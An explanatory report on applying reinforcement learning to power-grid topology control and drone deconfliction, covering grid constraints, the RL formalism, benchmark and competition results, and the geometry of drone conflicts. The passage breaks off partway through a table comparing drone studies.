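# Reinforcement learning in power grid control and drone traffic management: safety assurance and the limits of automation

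## What is being decided, and what is reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have proposed using it to control electricity transmission networks and to manage the low-altitude airspace where drones fly. Both need a steady stream of correct decisions, and a bad one can hurt people who had no part in it, so anyone who wants to use a trained program there has to show that it is safe enough.

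A transmission network, or grid, carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to substations near users. The transmission system operator (TSO) is the organisation that runs the grid, and the control-room operator is the person who monitors it and orders changes. Drone traffic management (UTM, or U-space in the European Union) is the set of services that coordinate low-altitude drone flights, including those beyond the pilot's sight.

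### Running a transmission grid

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) is a white paper that introduces grids to machine-learning researchers. It lists three constraints that must hold everywhere on the network at all times.

Electricity supply must match consumption. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, likens an interconnected grid to one big machine whose generators all turn in step (*Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document*, 2021). When consumption exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America). Kelly and colleagues write that a grid is likely to collapse when its frequency is roughly 2 hertz away from nominal.

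Power lines must stay within their thermal limits. The heat in a line grows with the square of the current, and a hot line expands and sags until current can jump to the ground. Line loading is the current divided by the thermal limit, so a loading above 1 means an overload. Power spreads over all available paths according to their electrical resistance, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. If a line disconnects, its power moves to the other lines at once and may overload them.

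Voltage must stay within a band, which Kelly and colleagues give as 90% to 110% of nominal. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal blacked out. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European TSOs, published an expert panel's finding that gaps in voltage control and several other factors led to fast voltage rises and a cascade of generators disconnecting. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

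A grid can meet all three constraints and still become overloaded if one line fails. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a loading of 0.7. If one fails, the other must carry all the power, and its loading rises to 1.4. N-1 security is the rule that the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single component, and in Europe it is law. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires TSOs to simulate a list of such losses at least every 15 minutes. A TSO may rely on corrective actions that it has prepared, and may plan for overloads that the equipment can bear for a short time. It need not comply with the rule during a switching sequence.

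When the simulation shows an overload, operators have two main remedies. A topology action switches lines or busbars so that power takes different paths. Busbars are the conductors inside a substation to which lines, generators and loads connect, and moving some connections to a second busbar splits the substation electrically in two. Redispatch changes the output of generators, which usually means paying for more expensive power. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. Operators manage voltage separately, using transformer settings, switchable capacitors and reactors, and requests to generators for more or less reactive power.

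Topology actions are the main reason that RL researchers took an interest in grids. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) say that these actions have a negligible cost compared with redispatch and that TSOs underuse them. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A substation with two busbars and ten connections has 512 distinct arrangements, and twenty such substations have about 10^54 between them, most of them useless. Kelly and colleagues say that control rooms cannot simulate the options in real time, so operators rely on experience. Switching also carries some risk, and the European Commission's regulation requires TSOs to consider whether a topology change could itself cause a failure or a short circuit.

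The control room is one of several things that act on the grid, and some of the others act much faster. In the table below, relay times come from Mathur's *Thinking fast and slow* (2026), frequency-control times from NERC, and dispatch and scheduling times from *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017).

| Time scale | What acts | What it does | The human part |
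|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 milliseconds | Protection relay | Detects a fault and trips a circuit breaker | None at the time; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| First minute | Spinning mass of generators, then their governors (speed controls) | Slows and then stops a change in frequency | None |
| 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control (AGC) | Brings frequency back to nominal | A dispatcher can add manual adjustments |
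| 5–180 minutes | Control room and its dispatch software | Balances supply and demand at least cost within line limits; relieves overloads | Operators decide |
| 12–24 hours ahead | Scheduling software and planning staff | Settles which power stations will run | Staff decide |

According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026), this separation by speed lets engineers treat stability, frequency and cost as separate problems. The paper adds that the electronics connecting solar farms and batteries respond much faster than old generators, and that some new designs would merge layers.

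None of the fast layers needs learning. AGC, which has run grids for decades, works from a formula. Leaving out small metering corrections, each balancing area computes its area control error (ACE) in megawatts:

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net exports, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $B$ is a negative number that sets the area's share of responsibility for supporting frequency. In NERC's worked example, an area with $B = -50$ MW per 0.1 hertz is scheduled to import 300 MW but imports 310, and its frequency is 60.01 hertz. Its ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it is generating 5 MW too little, even though the frequency is slightly high. Software turns errors like this into signals to power stations every 2 to 4 seconds, according to *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022), without anyone approving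 each signal.

### Keeping drones apart

Conventional air traffic control relies on people talking by radio. Each sector of en-route airspace has a controller or a team with its own radio frequency, according to *GEN 3.3 Air Traffic Services* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. This is hard to scale, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies controllers' capacity to monitor traffic as the main limit on how many aircraft an airspace can take.

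Planners have therefore designed drone traffic without such a controller. Under the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, drone operators manage their own flights within limits that the regulator sets and coordinate through automated systems that exchange data. Operators are still responsible for their own drones, but no person monitors all the traffic and keeps it apart.

Three layers of protection take that person's place. Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a NASA report, describe them as follows:

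- Strategic deconfliction removes conflicts between flight plans before take-off, for example by delaying a departure.
- Tactical deconfliction changes a drone's speed, heading or height in flight. It begins about three minutes before a predicted near-collision. A second stage, which engineers call detect and avoid, handles conflicts that are still unresolved, or that nobody had noticed, with a minute or less to go.
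- Collision avoidance is the last-moment manoeuvre by equipment on board, when separation has already failed.

The layers back each other up because each one misses some conflicts. Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* reports a joint study with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory of simulated drone traffic over Denver. Strategic deconfliction cut mid-air collisions by 99% when participation was high and 95% of flights largely kept to their plans. When participation dropped to 75%, the safety benefit fell by 25% in simple traffic and by 41% in complex traffic. The 99% is probably a favourable case, since Airbus was developing such services itself and the study did not cover weather or restricted airspace. The drop in benefit is more useful because it shows how much is left to the tactical layer when some operators don't participate.

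European rules require certified staff in real-time grid operation, and the transmission system operator (TSO) remains responsible for security in its area. A trained program can therefore start as an adviser to the people who already make the decisions. The tactical layer of drone traffic, by contrast, has no controller to advise, so the software has to act unless the drone's own pilot is watching closely.

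### The formalism

Reinforcement learning (RL) treats a task as a Markov decision process, a sequence of steps in which a program (the "agent") observes a situation, acts and receives a score. The situation then changes, and the next step begins. The examples below come from Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator from the French transmission system operator RTE, and from NASA's drone work. Both are research simulations in which the program's choices take effect without human approval.

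- The **state** $s_t$ is what the program observes at step $t$. On the grid this includes loads, generation and line connections; for drones, the positions of the two aircraft and details of their conflict.
- The **action** $a_t$ is what it does next: a topology action or redispatch on the grid, a change of heading for a drone.
- The **transition probability** $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ says how likely each next state is.
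- The **reward** $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the score for that step. NASA's reward combines distance from the other drone with energy use.
- The **policy** $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the decision rule: the probability of choosing each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If it matters how long a line has been overloaded, the state has to include that.

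Training looks for the policy that earns the most over a whole run, on average. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step. The discounted return $G$ of one run is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Chance plays a part in every run, so what training tries to raise is the expected return, the average of $G$ over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce from a starting state $s$:

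$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Grid2Op moves in five-minute steps, so 100 steps are a little over eight hours. A blackout 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full weight in the present decision if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.003% if $\gamma = 0.9$, which is practically no influence at all.

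The $\mathbb{E}$ matters as much for safety, because it stands for an average. Suppose policy A earns 100 points every day, and policy B earns 101 except on one day in 10,000, when it blacks out the region and scores −1,000. B averages about 100.9, so training favours B. A designer can make A the better choice by setting the blackout score below about −9,900, but protection then depends on picking the right number, and on the simulator producing blackouts often enough for the program to learn from them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard RL maximises expected reward and gives no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action.

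Learning itself goes by small corrections. One common method keeps an estimate $V$ of how good each state is and adjusts it after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the program expected and what it expects after seeing one more reward $r_{t+1}$ and one more state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the new expectation. In deep RL, a neural network holds the estimates because there are far too many states to list. Learning this way takes a great many mistakes. Kelly and colleagues point out that a program can't be allowed to make them on a physical grid, so training happens in a simulator.

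### What is not reinforcement learning

**Dynamic programming** works on the same kind of decision process. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If engineers can write down the transition probabilities and rewards, and the states are few enough, a computer can solve this directly with no trial and error. RL estimates the solution from experience instead. Aviation has a good example of the difference. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system long in service on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend according to fixed rules. Its successor ACAS X also advises pilots, but its designers wrote down a probabilistic model of where aircraft will go and computed the best advice from it in advance. That is dynamic programming, and people often mistake it for RL. The border is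 blurry in places, since some RL methods learn a model or use a given one to plan ahead.

**Mathematical optimisation** starts from an explicit objective and explicit constraints, and a solver searches for the best values. Dispatch software works this way. Any solution the solver finds satisfies every constraint written into the model, which a trained policy alone cannot guarantee. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that topology is hard to optimise because combining on/off switching with the nonlinear physics of alternating current makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Many published approaches simplify the problem by ignoring voltage or treating one moment in isolation, although optimisation can plan over time, as in day-ahead scheduling. The case for RL is mostly speed, because the heavy computation happens in training and a trained policy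 then produces a decision almost at once.

**Supervised learning** fits a model to examples with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists forecasting, fault detection and estimating the state of the grid among the established uses of machine learning in power grids. It lists voltage regulation, frequency control and energy storage among the tasks that researchers have tried with RL. A model that forecasts tomorrow's wind may influence a decision, but it does not choose an action.

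### Advising, acting and continuing to learn

Decision support is software that proposes options while a person decides. Closed-loop control is software whose output takes effect without a person approving each action. The distinction doesn't depend on the method the software uses. Relays and AGC, both in everyday use, are closed-loop control without RL. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room, uses optimisation to present several options with the evidence for and against each. The same trained policy could serve in either role, but the time available limits the choice. A control-room operator can weigh a redispatch proposal over several minutes. A relay trips too quickly for anyone to approve it, and a 90-second cascade leaves little time to read a recommendation.

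A policy can also be fixed or still learning. During training, NASA's drone program sometimes picks a random action to discover what works. Afterwards, it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If its developers then freeze the neural network, the policy that flies is the one they tested. For control rooms, Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose an assistant that keeps adjusting to its operators' feedback. It might become more useful over time, but its developers would have to decide how much it can change before the old test results stop applying.

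## How does a learned controller run a power grid?

Researchers who apply RL to transmission grids mostly work on Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French TSO, RTE, launched in 2019. Entrants submit a program that has to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks. RTE's Grid2Op software simulates the grid. The programs run in closed loop, but only in simulation. The same is true of all the benchmark and competition results that follow, with or without RL.

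### The rules

One run, or episode, lasts between a week and a month and is divided into five-minute steps. At each step the program observes the loading of every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every load, which lines are connected, and how long each overload has lasted. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, uses 473 numbers to describe a grid with 14 substations and 4,460 for one with 118.

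The program can then take a topology action, change the output of generators and batteries, or do nothing. After switching a line or substation, it has to leave that equipment alone for a few steps, because frequent switching wears it out. Generators can change their output only at a limited rate.

In MARL2Grid-TR, a step then runs as follows:

1. Random events, such as bad weather, disconnect lines.
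2. The program's actions take effect.
3. The simulator updates the waiting times and starts any scheduled maintenance.
4. It calculates the new power flows. If part of the grid has come apart from the rest, or supply no longer meets demand, the episode ends there.
5. It disconnects any line that has been overloaded for more than three steps in a row, and the program gets its next observation.

Each line has its own overload counter, which goes up by one at every step when the line's loading is above 1 and otherwise returns to zero. A line also trips immediately if its loading exceeds a hard limit, which is 2 in the 2026 competition, according to entrants Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. A program therefore has about fifteen minutes, or three actions, to deal with a modest overload and no time to deal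 with a severe one. When a line trips, it may start the counters on other lines.

Benchmarks usually report survival, the share of the episode that passes before the grid collapses. Competitions count money as well. The 2026 score for each scenario was

$$\text{score} = 0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}}$$

where both parts run from −100 to 100. The operating part $C_{\text{op}}$ falls as costs rise, including the cost of a blackout. It is −100 for an immediate collapse and 0 for a program that never acts. The low-carbon part $C_{\text{lc}}$ rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

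The designers choose the reward the program trains on, so it may differ from the score. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), another Grid2Op benchmark, adds up three terms with adjustable weights: a small bonus for every step survived, a term that rises with spare line capacity and turns negative for overloads, and a penalty for redispatch and energy losses.

### Where the huge number of actions comes from

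Take a substation with two busbars and $n$ pieces of equipment (lines, generators and loads). Each piece can go on either busbar, which makes $2^n$ combinations. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so half of these are duplicates. Leaving out the starting arrangement, with everything on one busbar, the number of possible changes is

$$N = 2^{n-1} - 1$$

For seven pieces of equipment, $N$ is 63, and for 17 it is 65,535. RL2Grid's formula gives 55 for the seven-piece substation, apparently because it also excludes arrangements that leave generators or loads on a busbar with no line.

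One large substation can therefore have more possible switching actions than all the others combined. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) gives about 60,000 switching actions for a 36-substation grid and 70,000 for the 118-substation grid, a small increase for a grid with three times as many substations. MARL2Grid-TR divides the larger grid into zones, and one zone of five substations has 65,706 of the roughly 73,000 actions. There are more than 5 billion ways to take two actions in a row.

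### One switching action, worked through

Suppose line A has a limit of 100 MW and carries 110 MW. (The numbers are invented, and limits in megawatts stand in for limits on current.) The program considers opening line B, which carries 50 MW. Engineers estimate the effect with a line-outage distribution factor, the share of B's flow that another line picks up when B opens. If the factor for A is −0.4, then

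$$f_A' = f_A + L_{A,B}\,f_B = 110 + (-0.4)\times 50 = 90 \text{ MW}$$

The factor is negative because B was delivering power that A then carried onward. With B open, some of that power takes a route that avoids A.

The factor comes from the layout of the network. Feeding in 1 MW at one end of B and taking it out at the other changes the flow on A by $\phi_A$ and the flow on B by $\phi_B$. The factor is then $L_{A,B} = \phi_A / (1 - \phi_B)$. Here $\phi_A = -0.2$ and $\phi_B = 0.5$ would give −0.4. If B is the only link between two parts of the grid, $\phi_B$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero, which indicates that opening B would split the grid.

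So far the action looks good. But B's power has to go somewhere, and line C takes half of it:

| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow before (MW) | Factor | Flow after (MW) | Loading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | −0.4 | 90 | 0.90 |
| C | 80 | 60 | +0.5 | 85 | 1.06 |

A is back within its limit and C is now overloaded. If nothing else changes, C will trip after a few steps, and some of its 85 MW may come back to A.

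Checking every line this way is quick, but the factors ignore reactive power, voltage changes and losses. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use them as a first screen. Their controller rejects any line opening that the factors predict would leave a line overloaded, so it would reject this one, and it keeps at most three of the rest. It then runs each of those through a full power-flow simulation before comparing it with the other options. A policy network on its own goes straight from observation to action, without this check. According to Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, early entrants already used the simulator to try out a network's top few proposals and keep the best one. The simulation's accuracy depends on its forecast, which can't include unannounced random outages.

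### How designers make the problem manageable

**Acting only under stress.** A controller that can act every five minutes has thousands of chances a month to disrupt a healthy grid. Most designs therefore include a hand-written rule that makes the controller do nothing while every line is below a threshold, such as a loading of 0.95 in RL2Grid. Zetto and colleagues trace this rule to a 2019 entry and write that all later L2RPN solutions used it. It prevents unnecessary switching and concentrates training on periods when lines are heavily loaded. Some versions also use quiet periods to return the grid to its original layout, as human operators tend to do. The rule decides when the controller acts but doesn't check its actions, so it is not a safety filter.

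Shortening the list of actions a controller can choose from speeds up learning, but may leave out the one arrangement that would have saved the grid. On the 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues start with 405 actions. Removing duplicates leaves 203, and two stricter filters leave 142 and 82. RL2Grid ranks actions by how long the simulated grid survives them, and its easiest 14-substation task keeps the best 50. Zetto and colleagues got their best results with 203 actions rather than 82, but that may not carry over to a grid with 70,000 actions, where some cutting is hard to avoid.

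**Actor-critic learning.** Deep Q-networks (DQN), an older RL method, estimate the long-run value of every action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods train two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how good each state is. The difference between the critic's estimate and the outcome trains both. It corrects the critic in the small steps described earlier, and it makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in similar states if the outcome was better than estimated, and less likely if it was worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for L2RPN, also limits how far one batch of experience can change these probabilities, so that a lucky or unlucky run doesn't ruin the policy.

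**Search in the style of AlphaZero.** AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. On the grid, the search tries sequences of switching actions in the simulator. Zetto and colleagues start it when a loading reaches 0.98 and allow up to 250 simulations. At each branching point the search follows the action with the highest value of

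$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average reward found so far after action $a$, $P$ is the probability the network assigns to that action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as an action is tried more often, so the search shifts from actions the network rates as probable to actions that have earned high rewards. The action whose branch kept the grid running longest then becomes a training example for the network.

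On the 14-substation grid, the search reached 98.43% survival, against 91.80% for a well-tuned PPO program. Both figures are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, so they overstate typical performance. The search needed about 40 million training steps, against roughly 100,000 for PPO.

The simplest reward, 1 if the grid is still running and 0 if it isn't, worked best. Controllers trained with it averaged 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for a composite reward with four terms. Giving the network only the line loadings worked at least as well as giving it everything. A version whose search used no learned guidance survived 7,220 steps after far less training than the original guided version, which survived 7,250. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

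In a hierarchical design, one policy might pick a substation and another the arrangement inside it, so that neither has to choose from the full list of actions. In a multi-agent design, several policies each control one part of the grid. AIhub's *The power of collaboration power grid control with multi agent reinforcement learning* (2023) presents a framework that combines the two. Dividing the grid reduces the number of actions unevenly. In MARL2Grid-TR, the smallest zone of the 118-substation grid has 52 actions, while the zone with the big substation still has 65,706. Each policy also observes only its own area, and a switch that helps there can overload a line somewhere else.

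**Continuous control.** Some decisions are amounts and not choices from a list. Voltage control is the standard case: the program sets voltage targets for generators, which can take any value within a range. Soft actor-critic (SAC) suits this because its actor produces a probability distribution over values. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \eta\,H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

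where the entropy $H$ measures how varied the policy's choices are and $\eta$ sets how much variety is worth. The bonus keeps the program from settling too early on one habit. Engineers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu took a voltage controller of this type into a control room. RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR have no voltage-control tasks, so their poor SAC results, which concern topology and redispatch, are not evidence about it.

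### What happens on larger grids

RL2Grid is a good place to see how standard methods cope, partly because TSO staff helped to design it. Its authors include people from RTE, the German TSO 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. It has 39 basic tasks, 32 on topology and 7 on redispatch. These are average survival rates for PPO on the easiest topology tasks, where 1 means a full month:

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the do-nothing rule | With the return-to-original-layout rule |
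|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random outages, batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The 14-substation grid is close to solved, but the others are far from it. DQN gained even more from the do-nothing rule on the small grid, going from 0.07 to 0.86. Marchesini and colleagues stopped all RL2Grid training after 48 hours of computing, so longer runs might do better. But 118 substations is still small compared with real transmission grids, which can have thousands of connection points.

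They also tried to train for safety directly. Their constrained version of PPO maximises the expected reward $J_R$ minus a penalty for breaking limits:

$$J_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(V_{C_i} - d_i)$$

$V_{C_i}$ is the expected number of violations of type $i$, $d_i$ is the number allowed, and $\lambda_i$ is a penalty weight that training adjusts. One set of tasks counts overloads and trips, and another counts unmet demand and splits in the grid. The constrained program did poorly even with 14 substations. It often exceeded its limits, and its overloads were worse than the unconstrained program's. The authors guess that the constraints made the task so hard that the program never learned to control the grid.

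Marchesini and colleagues asked in MARL2Grid-TR whether several cooperating policies do better than one. They tested the trained programs on two years of data:

| Controller | Uses RL? | Topology, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | No | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Only reconnects lines | No | not reported | 0.34 |
| PPO, one policy that sees the whole grid | Yes | 0.38 | 0.67 |
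| MAPPO, several policies trained together with PPO | Yes | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| QPLEX, several policies based on action values | Yes | 0.04 | not reported |
| MASAC, several policies trained with SAC | Yes | not reported | 0.25 |

Dividing the work clearly helped with topology control on the small grid, but MAPPO failed at topology control on the large one. For redispatch on the large grid, the single policy eventually outperformed MAPPO, but it needed about 10 million training steps and was still behind at 3 million. The scenarios are harsh, and a grid left alone lasts about two days out of seven. Even so, a score of 0.67 means the grid lasts less than five days on average before it collapses.

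The paper gives four reasons for that failure. Useful sequences of switches are too rare to find by chance. Actions that relieve one zone overload distant lines. Penalties arrive late and apply to every policy, so training can't trace them to the actions that caused them. A bad early switch often can't be undone before the grid collapses. The do-nothing rule, which helped a lot in RL2Grid, cut survival to about 20% when several policies controlled topology, probably because it left too few chances to train them together.

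Results for redispatch conflict across studies, so these tables should be compared with care. Zetto and colleagues found redispatch much weaker than topology on the small grid, with PPO survival at 20.7% against 40.3%. RL2Grid shows a similar gap, but MARL2Grid-TR treats redispatch as the easier problem. The difference probably comes from the set-up, since MARL2Grid-TR uses a reward based on spare line capacity and adds a rule that reconnects lines automatically. Topology results vary just as much, so knowing that a controller uses PPO gives little indication of how good it is. On the same 14-substation grid, one PPO policy survived 38% of the time in MARL2Grid-TR and 74% in RL2Grid with 50 preselected actions, rising to 99% when the do-nothing rule was added.

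None of these benchmarks fully enforces N-1 security. They disconnect lines at random, whereas a transmission system operator has to check the loss of each component. RL2Grid also notes that its data are synthetic, that real substations don't allow every piece of equipment to connect to every busbar, and that operators would do everything they could to prevent an overload rather than wait for the line to trip.

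### The 2026 competition

Earlier competitions did not settle whether learning was the important part of a successful controller. Zetto and colleagues list winners based on deep Q-learning in 2019, an AlphaZero-style method in 2022 and PPO with added rules in 2023, but systems without RL also took several top-three places. Interest was wide at first. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* reports more than 300 participants in the late-2020 edition, while TU Delft, the Dutch university that gave the 2023 edition its name, recorded 90 registrations and 12 teams.

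AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include RTE and the transmission system operator TenneT (AI4REALNET, 2026), revived the series. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced contests for power grids, railways and air traffic. The grid contest used one-week scenarios on a network of 118 substations and 186 lines. A simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning in three regions. It was set to strike each region about every 32 hours, for two hours on average. At each step, a program could rearrange one substation and switch one line per region.

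The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues had no learned policy. When it forecasts serious congestion, it collects candidate actions from three main sources: a library of 907 busbar arrangements that had relieved stress in earlier simulations, new arrangements near the overloaded lines, and optimisation programs for generators and batteries. It simulates each candidate two steps ahead, or ten minutes, and gives the resulting grid a cost. The main part of that cost is

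$$\Psi = -\sum_\ell \big[1-\rho_\ell\big]_+^2 + 200 \sum_\ell w_\ell \big[\rho_\ell - 1\big]_+^2$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the loading of line $\ell$ and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_\ell$ rises from 1 to 4 as the line's overload counter approaches its limit. Spare capacity lowers the cost a little and overloads raise it a lot. On this cost alone, opening B in the worked example would beat doing nothing: counting only lines A and C, with $w = 1$, it cuts the cost from 1.94 to 0.77. But the controller would never get as far as comparing the two, because its screen for line openings rejects B over the overload on C. If an overload persists, it also checks whether its choice survives eight steps.

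The controller completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios, with a score of 64.39. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five-minute step. Part of its success came from a competition rule that let it prevent attacks by keeping certain lines disconnected. In the validation phase it had scored higher (72.93) but completed fewer scenarios (184 of 208), and the team has not yet found out why.

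Krame Kadurha and colleagues also removed one component of the controller at a time and reran 764 practice scenarios. The full controller completed 706. Without OptimCVXPY, an existing optimisation program that proposes changes to generators and batteries, it completed 631. OptimCVXPY alone completed 70, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, mostly because it ended up proposing changes the generators couldn't make. Its proposals became useful when the controller simulated them before acting.

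The team had tried learning in earlier versions, in three places:

- A learned proposer added candidate actions. Any gain was too small for the evaluation to detect.
- A learned value function ranked the candidates. The best one only tied with the hand-written cost.
- A learned policy chose actions directly, without comparing simulations. It performed worse after training than before.

A side experiment helps explain the ranking result. The team trained models to predict whether the grid would survive an outage 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that didn't, the models picked the right one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy that can't tell good actions from bad ones much better than that adds little to a ten-minute simulation.

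Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that these findings concern the models, features and labels they tested, not learned control in general. That seems right, and there are two more reasons for caution. First, their controller also relies on experience, since they built its library from simulations and used 33 evaluations on the validation scenarios to decide which mechanisms to keep. Second, although it was among the five top-ranked entries, their paper gives only the computing times of the other four (6,744 to 57,763 seconds, against 17,384 for theirs), not their methods, so some of those entries may well have used RL. The result is good evidence that a controller can be competitive without a learned policy, but it provides no evidence that such a controller beats the best learned one. The team still thinks learning might be useful for proposing actions that are not in the library, with simulation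 used to evaluate them.

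## How does a learned controller keep drones apart?

A drone about to pass too close to another can only turn, change speed, climb or descend, whereas a grid controller has to find one useful switching action among thousands. Simple geometry can keep two drones apart, so the case for RL rests on harder situations, with dense traffic, unreliable position data or operators competing for the same airspace. All the RL systems described here acted in closed loop, but only in simulation.

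### The geometry of a conflict

Each drone has a protected zone around it. A loss of separation, or intrusion, occurs when another drone enters that zone. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. The usual prediction, which Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) set out in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, assumes that both drones keep their current course and speed.

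Let $(x, y)$ be the other drone's position relative to one's own, and $(u, v)$ its relative velocity. The two drones are closest after a time

$$t_{\text{cpa}} = -\frac{xu + yv}{u^2 + v^2}$$

and their distance at that moment is

$$d_{\text{cpa}} = \sqrt{(x + u\,t_{\text{cpa}})^2 + (y + v\,t_{\text{cpa}})^2}$$

where "cpa" stands for closest point of approach. If $d_{\text{cpa}}$ is smaller than the required separation $R$, there is a conflict, unless the drones will be at safely different heights at the time.

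Suppose two drones are 600 m apart and closing head-on at 30 m/s. Their paths are offset by 20 m, and they must pass at least 50 m apart. (The numbers are invented.) Then $x = 600$, $y = 20$, $u = -30$ and $v = 0$, so the drones are closest after 20 seconds, at a distance of 20 m. One of them has to move 30 m sideways, which takes a sideways speed of about

$$\frac{R - d_{\text{cpa}}}{t_{\text{cpa}}} = \frac{50 - 20}{20} = 1.5 \text{ m/s}$$

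If the drone waits until 5 seconds remain, it needs a sideways speed of about 6 m/s, which takes time to reach. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² covers only 25 m in 5 seconds, so it would already be too late.

Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric method that needs no training, does essentially this calculation. It finds the smallest velocity change that moves the closest point of approach to the edge of the protected zone. If both drones use it, each moves away from the other without exchanging messages, and in this example they would pass about 80 m apart.

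Keeping drones apart is harder when there are more of them, because a turn that avoids one drone may cause a conflict with another. Groot and colleagues argue that geometric methods plan only one action ahead and run out of conflict-free options as traffic gets denser. An RL policy is trained to maximise reward over a whole flight, so it could learn to make a small detour early to prevent a conflict later.

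### What the policy observes, does and earns

RL for separation began with conventional aircraft. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) proposed training many aircraft together in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator from TU Delft that several later drone studies also use. RL is still a minority approach. The review *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for UAV Deconfliction* (2025) found 21 publications on RL from 2020 to 2025 and 37 on deep learning.

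Three studies of tactical deconfliction set up the learning problem differently. Yarramreddy and colleagues at NASA trained one drone to avoid another. Groot and colleagues trained drones to climb and descend through layers of cruising traffic. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each over a suburb of Dallas.

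| | Yarramreddy and colleagues | Groot and colleagues | Sharifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Ten numbers, including time to conflict and the other drone's relative position and velocity | Own motion and target height, plus nine details of each of the three most urgent neighbours | Own speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint; similar details of nearby drones ahead |
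| Actions | One of 91 headings, up to 45° either side of the route | Any change of heading, speed and climb rate within limits | Slow down, hold speed or speed up, every 3 seconds |
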